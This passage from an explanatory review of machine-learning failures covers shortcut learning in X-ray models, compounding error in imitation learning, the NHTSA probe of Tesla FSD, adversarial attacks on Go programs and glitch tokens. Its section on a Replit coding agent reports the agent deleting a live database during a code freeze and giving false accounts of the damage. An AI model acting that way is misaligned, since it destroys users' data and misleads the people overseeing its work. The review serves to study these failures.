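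Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by 56 points, so differences between seeds explain very little of the drop. But they do show that the usual test doesn't determine important parts of a model's behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues think their method understates the problem, because engineers make many arbitrary choices besides the seed.

Some shortcuts come from the training data, not from chance. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that isn't in the photograph, so a model may need the marks to get the best possible score. Every model trained on such data is likely to fail in the same way on an unmarked lesion. Fixing this requires changing the data, because choosing more carefully among equally good models won't help.

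### What the chest X-ray models had learned

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained and tested neural networks using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

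Much of the network's 0.931 score came from telling the two hospitals apart. About 34 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would score 0.861. When tested on X-rays from a single hospital, where the hospital's identity is no help, the network scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The pooled test had exaggerated the network's ability, which didn't really get worse in Indiana.

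A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token wouldn't have solved the problem, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95 percent certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished without error between portable X-rays taken in the emergency department and those taken on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only after looking through the images.

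To find out whether networks would exploit such clues, Zech and colleagues assembled several sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with 5 percent pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9 percent and NIH 0.1 percent, the AUC rose to 0.899 on X-rays from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. This is the best evidence in the study, because the researchers changed how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals and kept everything else as similar as they could. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.

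Networks trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH, and those trained only at NIH scored 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, but neither group did significantly worse in Indiana. Mount Sinai labelled X-rays as pneumonia more liberally, so differences in labelling may explain part of the drop between Mount Sinai and NIH.

COVID-19 detectors are a more extreme case. Several teams trained them with all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a data set from 408 positive X-rays, taken from figures in scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half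 of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Neither simpler networks nor a stricter definition of a positive X-ray improved the results.

DeGrave and colleagues first used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the edges of the image and arrows added for publication. The researchers then trained another network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones. It made the lungs more opaque, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it often changed the markers too. Finally, they swapped the markers between positive and negative X-rays by hand, which shifted the predicted odds of the disease significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. The swap is more convincing evidence than the maps because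 it changes only the markers and measures the effect on the prediction.

Testing a network on X-rays from an outside hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either source, so if COVID-19 were more common among men in both places, a network could rely on sex and still do well on the outside test. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that looks for the tube may do well at any hospital but miss patients who haven't been treated.

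A model's performance can also fall on new data from the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a longer period.

People often explain shortcuts with a story about tanks rather than with published data like the X-ray studies. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to find camouflaged tanks, and it seemed to work perfectly until someone noticed that all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days. The story is probably a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions in which the network learned the clouds, the shadows, the trees or the way a laboratory had developed the film, but finds no original source. The story probably grew out of a speculative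 question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. A related story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow, has a real source, but the researchers had trained that network badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

### Why a driving model that sees more can drive worse

Shortcuts also affect imitation learning, in which a model learns from recordings of a human driver. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on recordings that show the dashboard can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When this model drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the model never gets the cue it needs to brake. If engineers cover the dashboard in the recordings,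 the model has to learn to predict braking from the pedestrian instead.

The brake light is a thought experiment, but a model can get the same information from any record of the driver's recent actions. Suppose a recording has ten frames per second and the driver presses or releases the brake once every ten seconds. A model that always repeats the previous action will be right in 99 frames out of 100. When that model drives, it repeats its own previous action, so if it sets off without braking, it will never brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread.

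De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games. For the games, they added a symbol to the screen showing the previous action and trained identical networks with and without it. Networks trained with the symbol either needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored fewer points in play.

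De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, only one of which received the car's past positions. The model with this history predicted the recorded driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989, where lower is better). When driving, however, it covered little more than half the distance the other model did and needed 2.9 interventions compared with 1.3. It also had more collisions, 6.5 compared with 3.4, but these counts varied so much that they are weaker evidence. De Haan and colleagues take the results as strong evidence of causal confusion, which is their term for mistaking something that accompanies an expert's action for its cause. The Atari results make it likely that the model was copying past actions, though Wang's experiment doesn't show this directly.

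Held-out recordings can't reveal this fault because a human is driving in all of them. In the cow example, the model fails when someone gives it an unusual picture, but the driving model breaks the pattern itself as soon as it controls the car, even on the same road in the same weather. Its mistakes can then lead to more mistakes.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose trying out different sets of causes. If a scene has n factors, there are 2^n possible sets that might cause the expert's action, or 1,024 for ten factors. They train one network that can act on any of these sets. To choose among the resulting policies, they either ask an expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most or let the policies act and see which earn the most reward. Both methods need more than recordings, and letting a policy drive on a public road is hard to justify if it might not brake.

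### Whether more data and larger models remove shortcuts

More data help if they include cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Another million pictures of cows on grass would leave the grass rule and the shape rule equally accurate. If 1 percent of the 5,000 cows stood on sand, the grass rule would get 50 of the 10,000 pictures wrong and score 99.5 percent. Training would then favour the shape rule, but only by half a percentage point, and the network might close that gap by keeping the grass rule and memorising the 50 exceptions.

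In Zech's X-ray study, pooling data from two hospitals gave the network more to train on, but it also let the network use the difference between the hospitals as a shortcut, which neither hospital's data allowed alone. The network trained on both still did somewhat better in Indiana (0.815) than those trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone (0.725 and 0.756), although the margins of error overlap. Equalizing disease rates closed the performance gap between the training hospitals and Indiana without adding data.

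More detailed labels can also help. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) found that finer annotations on chest X-rays made networks use more appropriate regions of the image and improved their diagnoses, particularly on data from other sources.

Larger models trained on more data make fewer of these errors. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their photograph experiment with BiT, a larger network first trained on JFT-300M, a set of about 300 million images. On the pixelated pictures, BiT's average accuracy was 55.5 percent, compared with 19.7 percent for ResNet-50. On ObjectNet, it was 52 percent, compared with 26 percent. But copies of BiT still diverged, even though they all shared the same first stage of training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 points on pictures with greatly altered contrast, compared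 with 0.1 on the usual test.

Recent models that answer questions about pictures still have the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns, such as an object that usually appears in a certain setting, and found that even the best often relied on them. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared the design choices of 194 models that link pictures and text with their performance on the group of pictures they handled worst, and concluded that scaling alone does not sufficiently reduce bias. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a remedy, on the premise that such models may rely on the background even when the object is missing. The 15 models in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better on the same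 patterns, but people can only test for patterns they have thought of. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, argue that no data set of any size covers every real situation and that nobody can know in advance which factors will make a deep network fail.

Researchers disagree more about how much performance models lose when shortcuts are removed than about whether shortcuts survive in larger models. D'Amour and colleagues expect the loss to be small when the cause is underspecification, since some of the equally accurate models already avoid the shortcut. When they removed the time stamps from the kidney data in a preliminary test, the model predicted just as well on the usual test. However, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* found that training on artificial examples helped models handle misleading patterns they had not seen before, but lowered their overall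 performance. One possible reason is that some of those patterns, like the ink marks around the skin lesions, carry real information about the answer in ordinary pictures, so a model that ignores them has less information to use.

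## How errors grow when the model's actions change what it sees next

A model that steers a car or moves a robot arm partly determines its own next input, so one mistake can lead to a situation where further mistakes are more likely. Researchers call this compounding error, and in some systems it can turn errors of a millimetre into errors of many metres. By contrast, an image classifier that mislabels one photograph is no more likely to mislabel the next.

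Most of the theory concerns imitation learning. In its simplest form, engineers record what an expert, such as a human driver, sees and does at each moment. They then fit a model that predicts the expert's action from what the expert saw. Finally, they let the model act. In a car, the model receives a camera picture and outputs a steering angle, the car moves, and the camera produces the next picture. The model is now a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in each situation.

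The model trains on pictures recorded while an expert drove, but once it is driving, its own actions affect what it sees next. A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few pictures taken from the edge of the lane and perhaps none from the verge. If the model steers slightly too far to the right, the next picture shows the road from an angle the expert never had, where training never penalised a bad action. The model may steer back if what it learned about lanes also applies there. But it may steer further right, which makes the next picture even less like those it was trained on. The first mistake can have any cause, including the causal confusion that makes a model repeat its own last action.

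### Why the cost can grow with the square of the time

In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved an upper bound on the harm from these errors. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) builds on that result. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1. For a car, the penalty might be 1 if the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. If the model picks a different action from the expert in a fraction e of the situations the expert encounters, its expected total penalty is at most T²e higher than the expert's.

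To see why, follow the model up to its first mistake. Until then it is on the expert's path, so its chance of making the first mistake at a given step is no larger than its error rate on that path at that step. These rates average e, so over T steps they add up to Te, and the chance that the model ever leaves the path is at most Te. Once it has left, the recordings give no information about what it will do. The worst case is a cost of 1 at every step, or T in all. Multiplying the two gives the bound:

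extra cost ≤ Te × T = T²e

When T = 1,000 and e = 0.0001, engineers who test the model on recordings of the expert should expect 0.1 errors in 1,000 steps, which looks excellent. But the bound on the extra cost is 100, a thousand times as large.

The actual loss can come close to this bound. On a cliff road where the first mistake is fatal and every step from then on counts as a loss of 1, about 90 percent of drives are flawless. The other 10 percent lose about 500 steps each, because the first mistake comes on average about halfway along. The average loss over all drives is about 48 steps, roughly half the bound. Ross and colleagues cite other problems in which the extra loss grows with the square of T, so nobody can prove a fundamentally better limit for plain imitation without further assumptions. On a drive ten times as long, the bound rises to 10,000, which is the most that 10,000 steps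 can lose, so an error rate of one in ten thousand no longer guarantees anything.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains the model on the situations its own actions lead to. Engineers first train a model on the expert's recordings. They then let this model act, and they record every situation it gets into. The expert gives the right action for each situation. The engineers add these examples to the earlier ones, train again on all of them, and repeat. At the end, they keep the model that did best in validation. If the early models perform too poorly to produce useful situations, the expert can take over some of the steps.

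The improved guarantee depends on how easily an expert could recover from a mistake. Let u be the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the model's error rate is e in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra cost is at most uTe. Suppose an expert would need at most five bad steps to get back on the road, so u is 5. With T = 1,000 and e = 0.0001 again, the bound is 0.5 instead of 100.

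The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two error rates are different quantities. A model that has to handle the edge of the road as well as the middle has more to learn, so its error rate may be higher. But even if it were ten times as high, the bound would be only 5.

DAgger offers much less on the cliff road. No expert can recover after the car has gone over, so u is about as large as T and the bound is no better than before. DAgger also requires an expert willing to label a great many situations and a place where an unfinished model can make mistakes. On public roads, these are the mistakes engineers most want to avoid. Ross and colleagues used two video games, a kart race with a human expert and Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, and DAgger did better than earlier methods in both. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still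 describes DAgger as a standard method.

### Exponential growth when actions are continuous

Ross and Bagnell's bound counts mistakes, which works for a game with a few buttons. But a steering wheel can turn by any angle, and a model will practically never choose exactly the expert's angle. If every difference counts as a mistake, e is 1 and the bound is T², more than the largest possible loss on the task. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that more data doesn't solve this, because a model can learn a smooth function to any accuracy and still almost never match it exactly. Rounding the angles to a fixed list doesn't solve it either, because rounding introduces an error that can grow.

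With continuous actions, the important thing is the size of a deviation and what happens to it from one step to the next. Suppose a car's distance from the expert's path grows by 10 percent at each step, and the model adds a new error of 1 mm:

next deviation = 1.1 × current deviation + 1 mm

Starting from zero, the deviation after n steps is 10 × (1.1^n − 1) mm. It is 16 mm after 10 steps, 1.2 metres after 50 and about 138 metres after 100. If the deviation shrank by 10 percent at each step instead, the same 1 mm errors would never add up to more than 10 mm. The model is equally accurate in both cases, so it would score the same in a test on the expert's recordings.

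Control engineers call a system stable if the effect of a disturbance fades with time. It would be natural to expect that a stable system is safe to imitate. Simchowitz and colleagues show that it may not be. They consider systems in which disturbances fade exponentially both when nobody acts and when the expert acts. For some families of such systems, a learner can get a small error on the expert's path, but whatever method it uses to produce a "simple" policy, there is a system in the family on which the error in use is at least proportional to

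1.05^H × (the error achievable on the expert's path)

The factor 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps, doubles about every 14 steps and reaches about 130 after 100. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

A one-dimensional example, simplified from theirs, shows why errors can grow. A state x should stay at zero, and the expert keeps it there. At each step the system multiplies x by a fixed number, either 1.1 or −1.1, and adds the action. The learner can't tell from the recordings which number it is, because x is zero in all of them. Near zero, any smooth policy amounts to choosing an action of k times x for some k. The state is then multiplied at each step by k + 1.1 in one system and k − 1.1 in the other. With k = −1.1, a deviation vanishes after one step in the first system but more than doubles in size at every step in the second. The two factors always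 differ by 2.2, so no k puts both between −1 and 1, the range in which deviations shrink.

In that example, the state grows without bound even if nobody acts, which makes the failure less surprising. The theorem uses systems with at least two dimensions in which doing nothing would be safe. The expert's recordings show these systems moving in only one direction. In one of the possible systems, the expert's actions in that direction cancel a natural link that had kept a second direction stable. The expert would compensate by correcting any deviation in the second direction, but no such deviation occurs in the recordings. The learner therefore copies the cancelling and has to guess the correction, and a guess that works in one system fails in another.

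Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated such a system. As training went on, the model's error on held-out recordings fell, but it performed worse in use. Random actions did better than any of the imitation methods because the system was stable and random errors didn't build on one another.

The theorem describes the worst case, using systems constructed to be hard, so it doesn't show that a given car or robot behaves this way. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions and can't try any out, so it doesn't apply to DAgger. A "simple" policy reacts smoothly to the current state alone, and any randomness it has is the same in every state. Policies that break one of these conditions can avoid the growth in error in the systems used for the proof.

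The result is worse if the system is unstable when nobody acts. In some unstable systems with enough dimensions, every policy that learns only from the expert's recordings fails, even if it has memory, and the error can double at each step until it reaches a ceiling. Simchowitz and colleagues found one exception. If the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the surrounding states, ordinary imitation works and the error grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

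These results apply only to continuous actions. When a model chooses from a fixed list, as in chess or in writing text, earlier theory shows that error grows no faster than a power of the number of steps, such as the square in Ross and Bagnell's bound.

### Two ways to stop the growth

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two fairly simple changes prevent errors from growing exponentially, each under its own conditions. Robotics engineers already use the first, action chunking, in which the policy outputs a sequence of actions and the robot carries them out without using new camera images in between.

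If the system is stable on its own, an error-prone model can do better by ignoring its input, because a deviation fades as long as the model doesn't react to it. Suppose a disturbance can at first grow fivefold and then fades by 10 percent per step. After 16 steps it has shrunk to 5 × 0.9^16, or 93 percent of its original size. A policy that waits at least that long before reacting gives the disturbance time to fade, though the exact wait needed also depends on how sharply the policy reacts to a change in the state. With long enough chunks, the total error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's path, however long the task. This guarantee no longer holds if the robot executes only the first action of each predicted chunk.

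Many robot arms should meet the stability condition, because the policy only sends target positions and a fast, conventional controller moves the arm to them. A car does not meet it, because a car pointing slightly off course keeps drifting out of its lane if nobody turns the wheel.

For systems that aren't stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances to the expert's actions before the machine executes them, but recording the actions the expert intended. The recordings then include recoveries from small deviations. Some recordings should stay undisturbed, since the disturbances also push the average path away from the one the expert would have taken. Unlike DAgger, this method takes a single round of recording and doesn't require putting a half-trained model in control. The proof assumes that the expert can bring the system back from a small disturbance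 and that both the expert and the system respond smoothly. In a standard simulation of a running two-legged robot, the method worked about as well as those that go back to the expert repeatedly.

It is less certain whether real tasks meet the condition for action chunking. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested it on twelve simulated tasks, such as picking up a can or hanging up a tool. Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged and measured whether the deviation grew or shrank. In most states, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. In the others, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and letting the policy react at every step rarely made a growing deviation clearly shrink.

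Errors usually grew slowly. In the recordings of one task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, the median rate was 0.017 per step, or about 50 percent over 24 steps. At the car example's 10 percent per step, errors would grow almost tenfold over the same 24 steps. Much of the growth came in the first few steps, so a short measurement can't reliably be extended to a whole task. Goyal's study is a single-author preprint and all its tasks are simulated, but it casts doubt on the idea that chunking works because robots absorb errors by themselves.

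In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) raised a similar doubt using a different method. On 90 simulated tasks, they compared chunking with a policy that chose each action separately, using a camera picture from several steps earlier. The delayed policy did as well or better. One reason is that people's actions depend on what they saw a moment before. In these recordings, the picture from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current one. Lazzati and colleagues agree that chunking reduces compounding error, but found a delay often reduces it enough on its own. In other tasks, they attribute part of the benefit to an averaging effect, because a chunked policy learns to predict the same action from several earlier pictures.

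Engineers have a method that clearly helps and a proof that it must help in stable systems, but the proof probably doesn't explain most of the benefit. This matters for safety because the guarantee applies only to stable systems, and a robot arm that is stable in free space may not be stable when it pushes against something.

### End-to-end driving from ALVINN to Tesla

The builders of the first end-to-end driving systems knew that recordings of good driving were not enough to train them. Dean Pomerleau trained the first version of ALVINN, which he described in 1989, on artificial pictures of roads seen from many positions and angles. When he later trained it on a human's driving, he shifted and rotated the recorded pictures so that the vehicle appeared to have drifted, and paired each picture with the steering that would bring the vehicle back.

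Nvidia's engineers used much the same idea in 2016, with a larger convolutional network and real roads. They mounted three cameras on the car while a person drove. The left and right cameras recorded roughly what the middle one would have seen if the car had been off to one side, and the engineers adjusted the steering angle for those pictures to point back towards the centre. When the network drove, it used only the middle camera.

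Both methods provide examples of recovery without letting the model make mistakes on the road or disturbing the human driver. They cover only the deviations their designers anticipated, which were small sideways shifts and turns. That was reasonable for systems that only steered along a road, but these examples would not help a car that has crept past the stop line at a junction, where the right action depends on the lights and the other traffic.

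Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which moved to a single network with version 12 in 2024, steers, controls speed, changes lanes and drives through junctions, but a person must supervise it at all times. In principle, this supervision gives Tesla the main data that DAgger needs, because a driver who takes over shows what an expert would do in a situation the model got into. Safety also depends on the driver noticing the model's mistake in time.

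### What the US investigation of Tesla has recorded

On 7 October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD (NHTSA, 2025). The investigation covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. Its opening document lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths, drawn from owner complaints, media reports and the crash reports that manufacturers must file.

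Most of the incidents are of two kinds. In the first, the car ran a red light or responded wrongly to it. NHTSA counted 18 complaints and one media report of this, plus six manufacturer reports in which a car entered a junction on red and crashed. Four of those crashes caused injuries. In at least some of the six, the car seems to have stopped completely, then driven on while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there.

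The second kind is driving into the wrong lane. Two manufacturer reports, 18 complaints and two media reports describe cars that entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn onto a road past wrong-way signs. Eleven reports describe cars going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a lane meant for going straight. Some reports describe more than one fault, so the counts overlap. In some cases the driver seems to have had little warning or time to intervene. NHTSA is mainly asking whether a supervising driver could have prevented the violation.

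NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla a long list of questions on 3 December 2025. By then it had 62 complaints, 14 manufacturer reports and four media reports that might be relevant. The investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage, and NHTSA announced no finding of a defect in the letter.

The 2026 news that NHTSA had stepped up its investigation of FSD was about a different case, which began in 2024 and concerns sun glare, fog and dust. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, NHTSA upgraded that case to an engineering analysis, which means the agency has enough evidence to think the problem may be real and significant. The upgrade doesn't show that the investigation of traffic violations has advanced.

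In the visibility case, NHTSA reviewed nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. FSD is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver, but in these crashes it failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until just before impact. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that an update Tesla made after the pedestrian's death would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

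### Why crash records don't reveal the cause

The opening document doesn't show that the red-light incidents resulted from replacing hand-written rules with a network. The investigation covers every version of FSD, including the earlier "Beta" versions, and the incident counts are not broken down by version, so some of the cars may have been running the older, rule-based software. In December, NHTSA asked Tesla which version each car had.

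Even for a car known to run a single network, many faults would look the same from outside. A car that stops at a red light and then sets off may have mistaken the light for green, or responded to the light for another lane. It may have relied on a shortcut, such as the car alongside starting to move. Or an earlier error may have left it in a position that human drivers are rarely in and that its training barely covered. A police report or a complaint would describe all of these as running a red light. Several incidents at one junction suggest a cause in the scene rather than chance, but they don't identify which part of the scene.

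The records that NHTSA requested would narrow this down. For each crash, the agency asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with what the system detected, what it planned to do, what warnings it gave and what the driver did. If the log shows a green light where the video shows a red one, the car misread the signal. If the log correctly shows red, the fault came later, but the log can't show why the car went. Finding the cause would take an experiment similar to swapping the markers on the chest X-rays, which only someone with access to the network can run. They would replay the same camera recordings to the same version of the network, change one thing at a time, such as the colour of the light or the movement of a neighbouring car, and see whether the decision changes.

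The incident counts also don't give a failure rate. Calculating one requires the number of miles driven with FSD engaged, which NHTSA has also requested, and a reasonably complete count of failures. In the visibility case, the agency thinks that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Outsiders can check very little of this. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on that investigation's page were redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes and reported the same difficulty with redacted records. Tesla's filings listed FSD or Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, as engaged in each crash, but this doesn't establish that the system caused the crash.

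### How superhuman Go programs lost to weak opponents

An opponent in a board game can deliberately lead a model into situations that its training left out, because each position depends on both players' moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

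These opponents won by leading KataGo into positions in which it made serious blunders, even though they did not play Go well themselves. KataGo's worst play was therefore far worse than its average play, and its results against strong, conventional opponents did not show this.

KataGo had an advantage over a model trained only on an expert's recordings because it learned mainly by playing against itself. Its training games therefore contained the positions that its own moves led to, much as DAgger's data do. But its opponent was also KataGo, so positions that arise only when the other player makes strange and apparently bad moves would have been rare. Training on the consequences of its own actions protects a model only when other players behave as they did during training. KataGo also has a hand-written search program that uses the network's outputs to look several moves ahead, but this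 did not protect it at the settings that Wang and colleagues tested.

The attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training against them. As with the altered digits that fooled separately trained networks, this suggests a weakness that the programs share rather than an accident in KataGo's parameters. The attack was simple enough that human experts could learn it and consistently beat superhuman programs without computer help during the game. An adversarial image usually depends on thousands of tiny changes that nobody could make by hand, so the human wins are stronger evidence of a broad gap in what the programs had learned.

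Wang and colleagues found that KataGo kept the core weakness even after adversarial training, which adds the attack to the training games. Opponents that had practised against KataGo achieved the 97 percent win rate, so that figure doesn't indicate how often the program would blunder against someone simply trying to play good Go.

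## Failures in language models and agents

KataGo's worst blunder was still a legal move on a Go board. A language model connected to a computer has a far wider range of outputs, because it produces text that a surrounding program can run as commands.

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This is enough for a chatbot. To make an agent, engineers also give the model a list of tools it can use, such as a file search or a database, and the format for requesting them. When a request appears in the output, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

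A vocabulary of 250,000 tokens allows about 10^108 sequences of 20 tokens. An agent's tools reject nearly all of them as meaningless, but the agent can still issue any command the tools accept. A database tool that can delete a test table can normally delete the customer records too, and the two commands may differ by one word. Training does little to distinguish them, because its first stage usually relies on cross-entropy, which treats all wrong answers alike.

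### A deleted database

In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze. Lemkin had told it to stop making changes. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", and Lemkin accused it of making up reports and user data to hide the damage.

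The model wrote a destructive command that contradicted the instructions in its input, and nothing stopped that command from reaching the live data. Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and kept the database there too, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The code freeze was only an instruction, which makes some of a model's outputs less probable but rules none out. If the agent's database account had lacked permission to delete live data, any command to delete it would have failed. Replit later separated its databases, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

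The agent's account of the incident was unreliable. It told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that also reverses database changes, and Replit did recover the data. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which many headlines repeated. It was answering an accusatory question from Lemkin, which Tom's Hardware quotes as "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" A confession is a likely continuation of that text, whatever caused the deletion. Finding the cause would require the full log and many runs of the same model from the same point.

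### Tokens that training left out

Some text makes a language model fail because the model never learned to process it. Engineers don't train language models entirely end to end. They first build a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and often use different text for this than for training the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes as tokens. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size.

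Any string common enough in the sample can become a token, including junk. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several tokens of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to one document that repeated a long nonsense word to show how long a Java variable name can be. Merging also leaves fragments behind. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a token for "TheNitrome", apparently left over from building the username "TheNitromeFan".

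The network receives each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. These numbers are parameters. In most models, if a token never occurs in the training text, changing its embedding can't change the loss, so the gradient is zero. The embedding stays at its random starting value unless the training procedure shrinks unused parameters towards zero. When a user types the token's string, the later layers receive numbers they were never trained to handle.

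Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found a set of such tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3. The models could not repeat the tokens correctly (summarised in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, 2026), and their replies reliably included insults aimed at Watkins. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but the tokens still caused strange behaviour in other OpenAI models.

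Land and Bartolo then searched two dozen models whose parameters anyone can download. For each model, they took the 2 percent of tokens with the most suspicious embeddings and tested each token with a repetitive prompt that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1 percent. Typically, 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary met this criterion.

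Two of the models show how much a mismatch between tokenizer and training text matters. GPT-NeoX 20B and its tokenizer were trained on the same data set, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other text, and 178 failed. The models differ in other ways too, but Land and Bartolo saw the same pattern elsewhere, with the most failures in models that reused a large tokenizer from another model.

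Recent models still have the problem. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) tested every token in ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Between 12 and 20 percent of tokens failed at least one of three tasks, which were repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. Repetition is the fairer test because many models spell and count badly for other reasons. The repetition failure rate was 6.8 percent of tokens for Qwen3.8-27B and 9.6 percent for Mistral-7B, an older model.

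Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, and Tang and colleagues counted 11,733 repetition failures in its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the gap must come from differences between the tests, so it doesn't show that the problem has grown that much since 2024. Tang and colleagues required an exact copy from a single prompt, and they included tokens that contain only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo had left out.

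Tang and colleagues also have good evidence that the token, rather than the text, causes most of these failures. Without changing the model or the text, they split each string into smaller tokens, finding the best split for each by trial. This fixed 85 percent of the failures on average. In their example, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts, but when the name contained a space, it correctly described an icon library.

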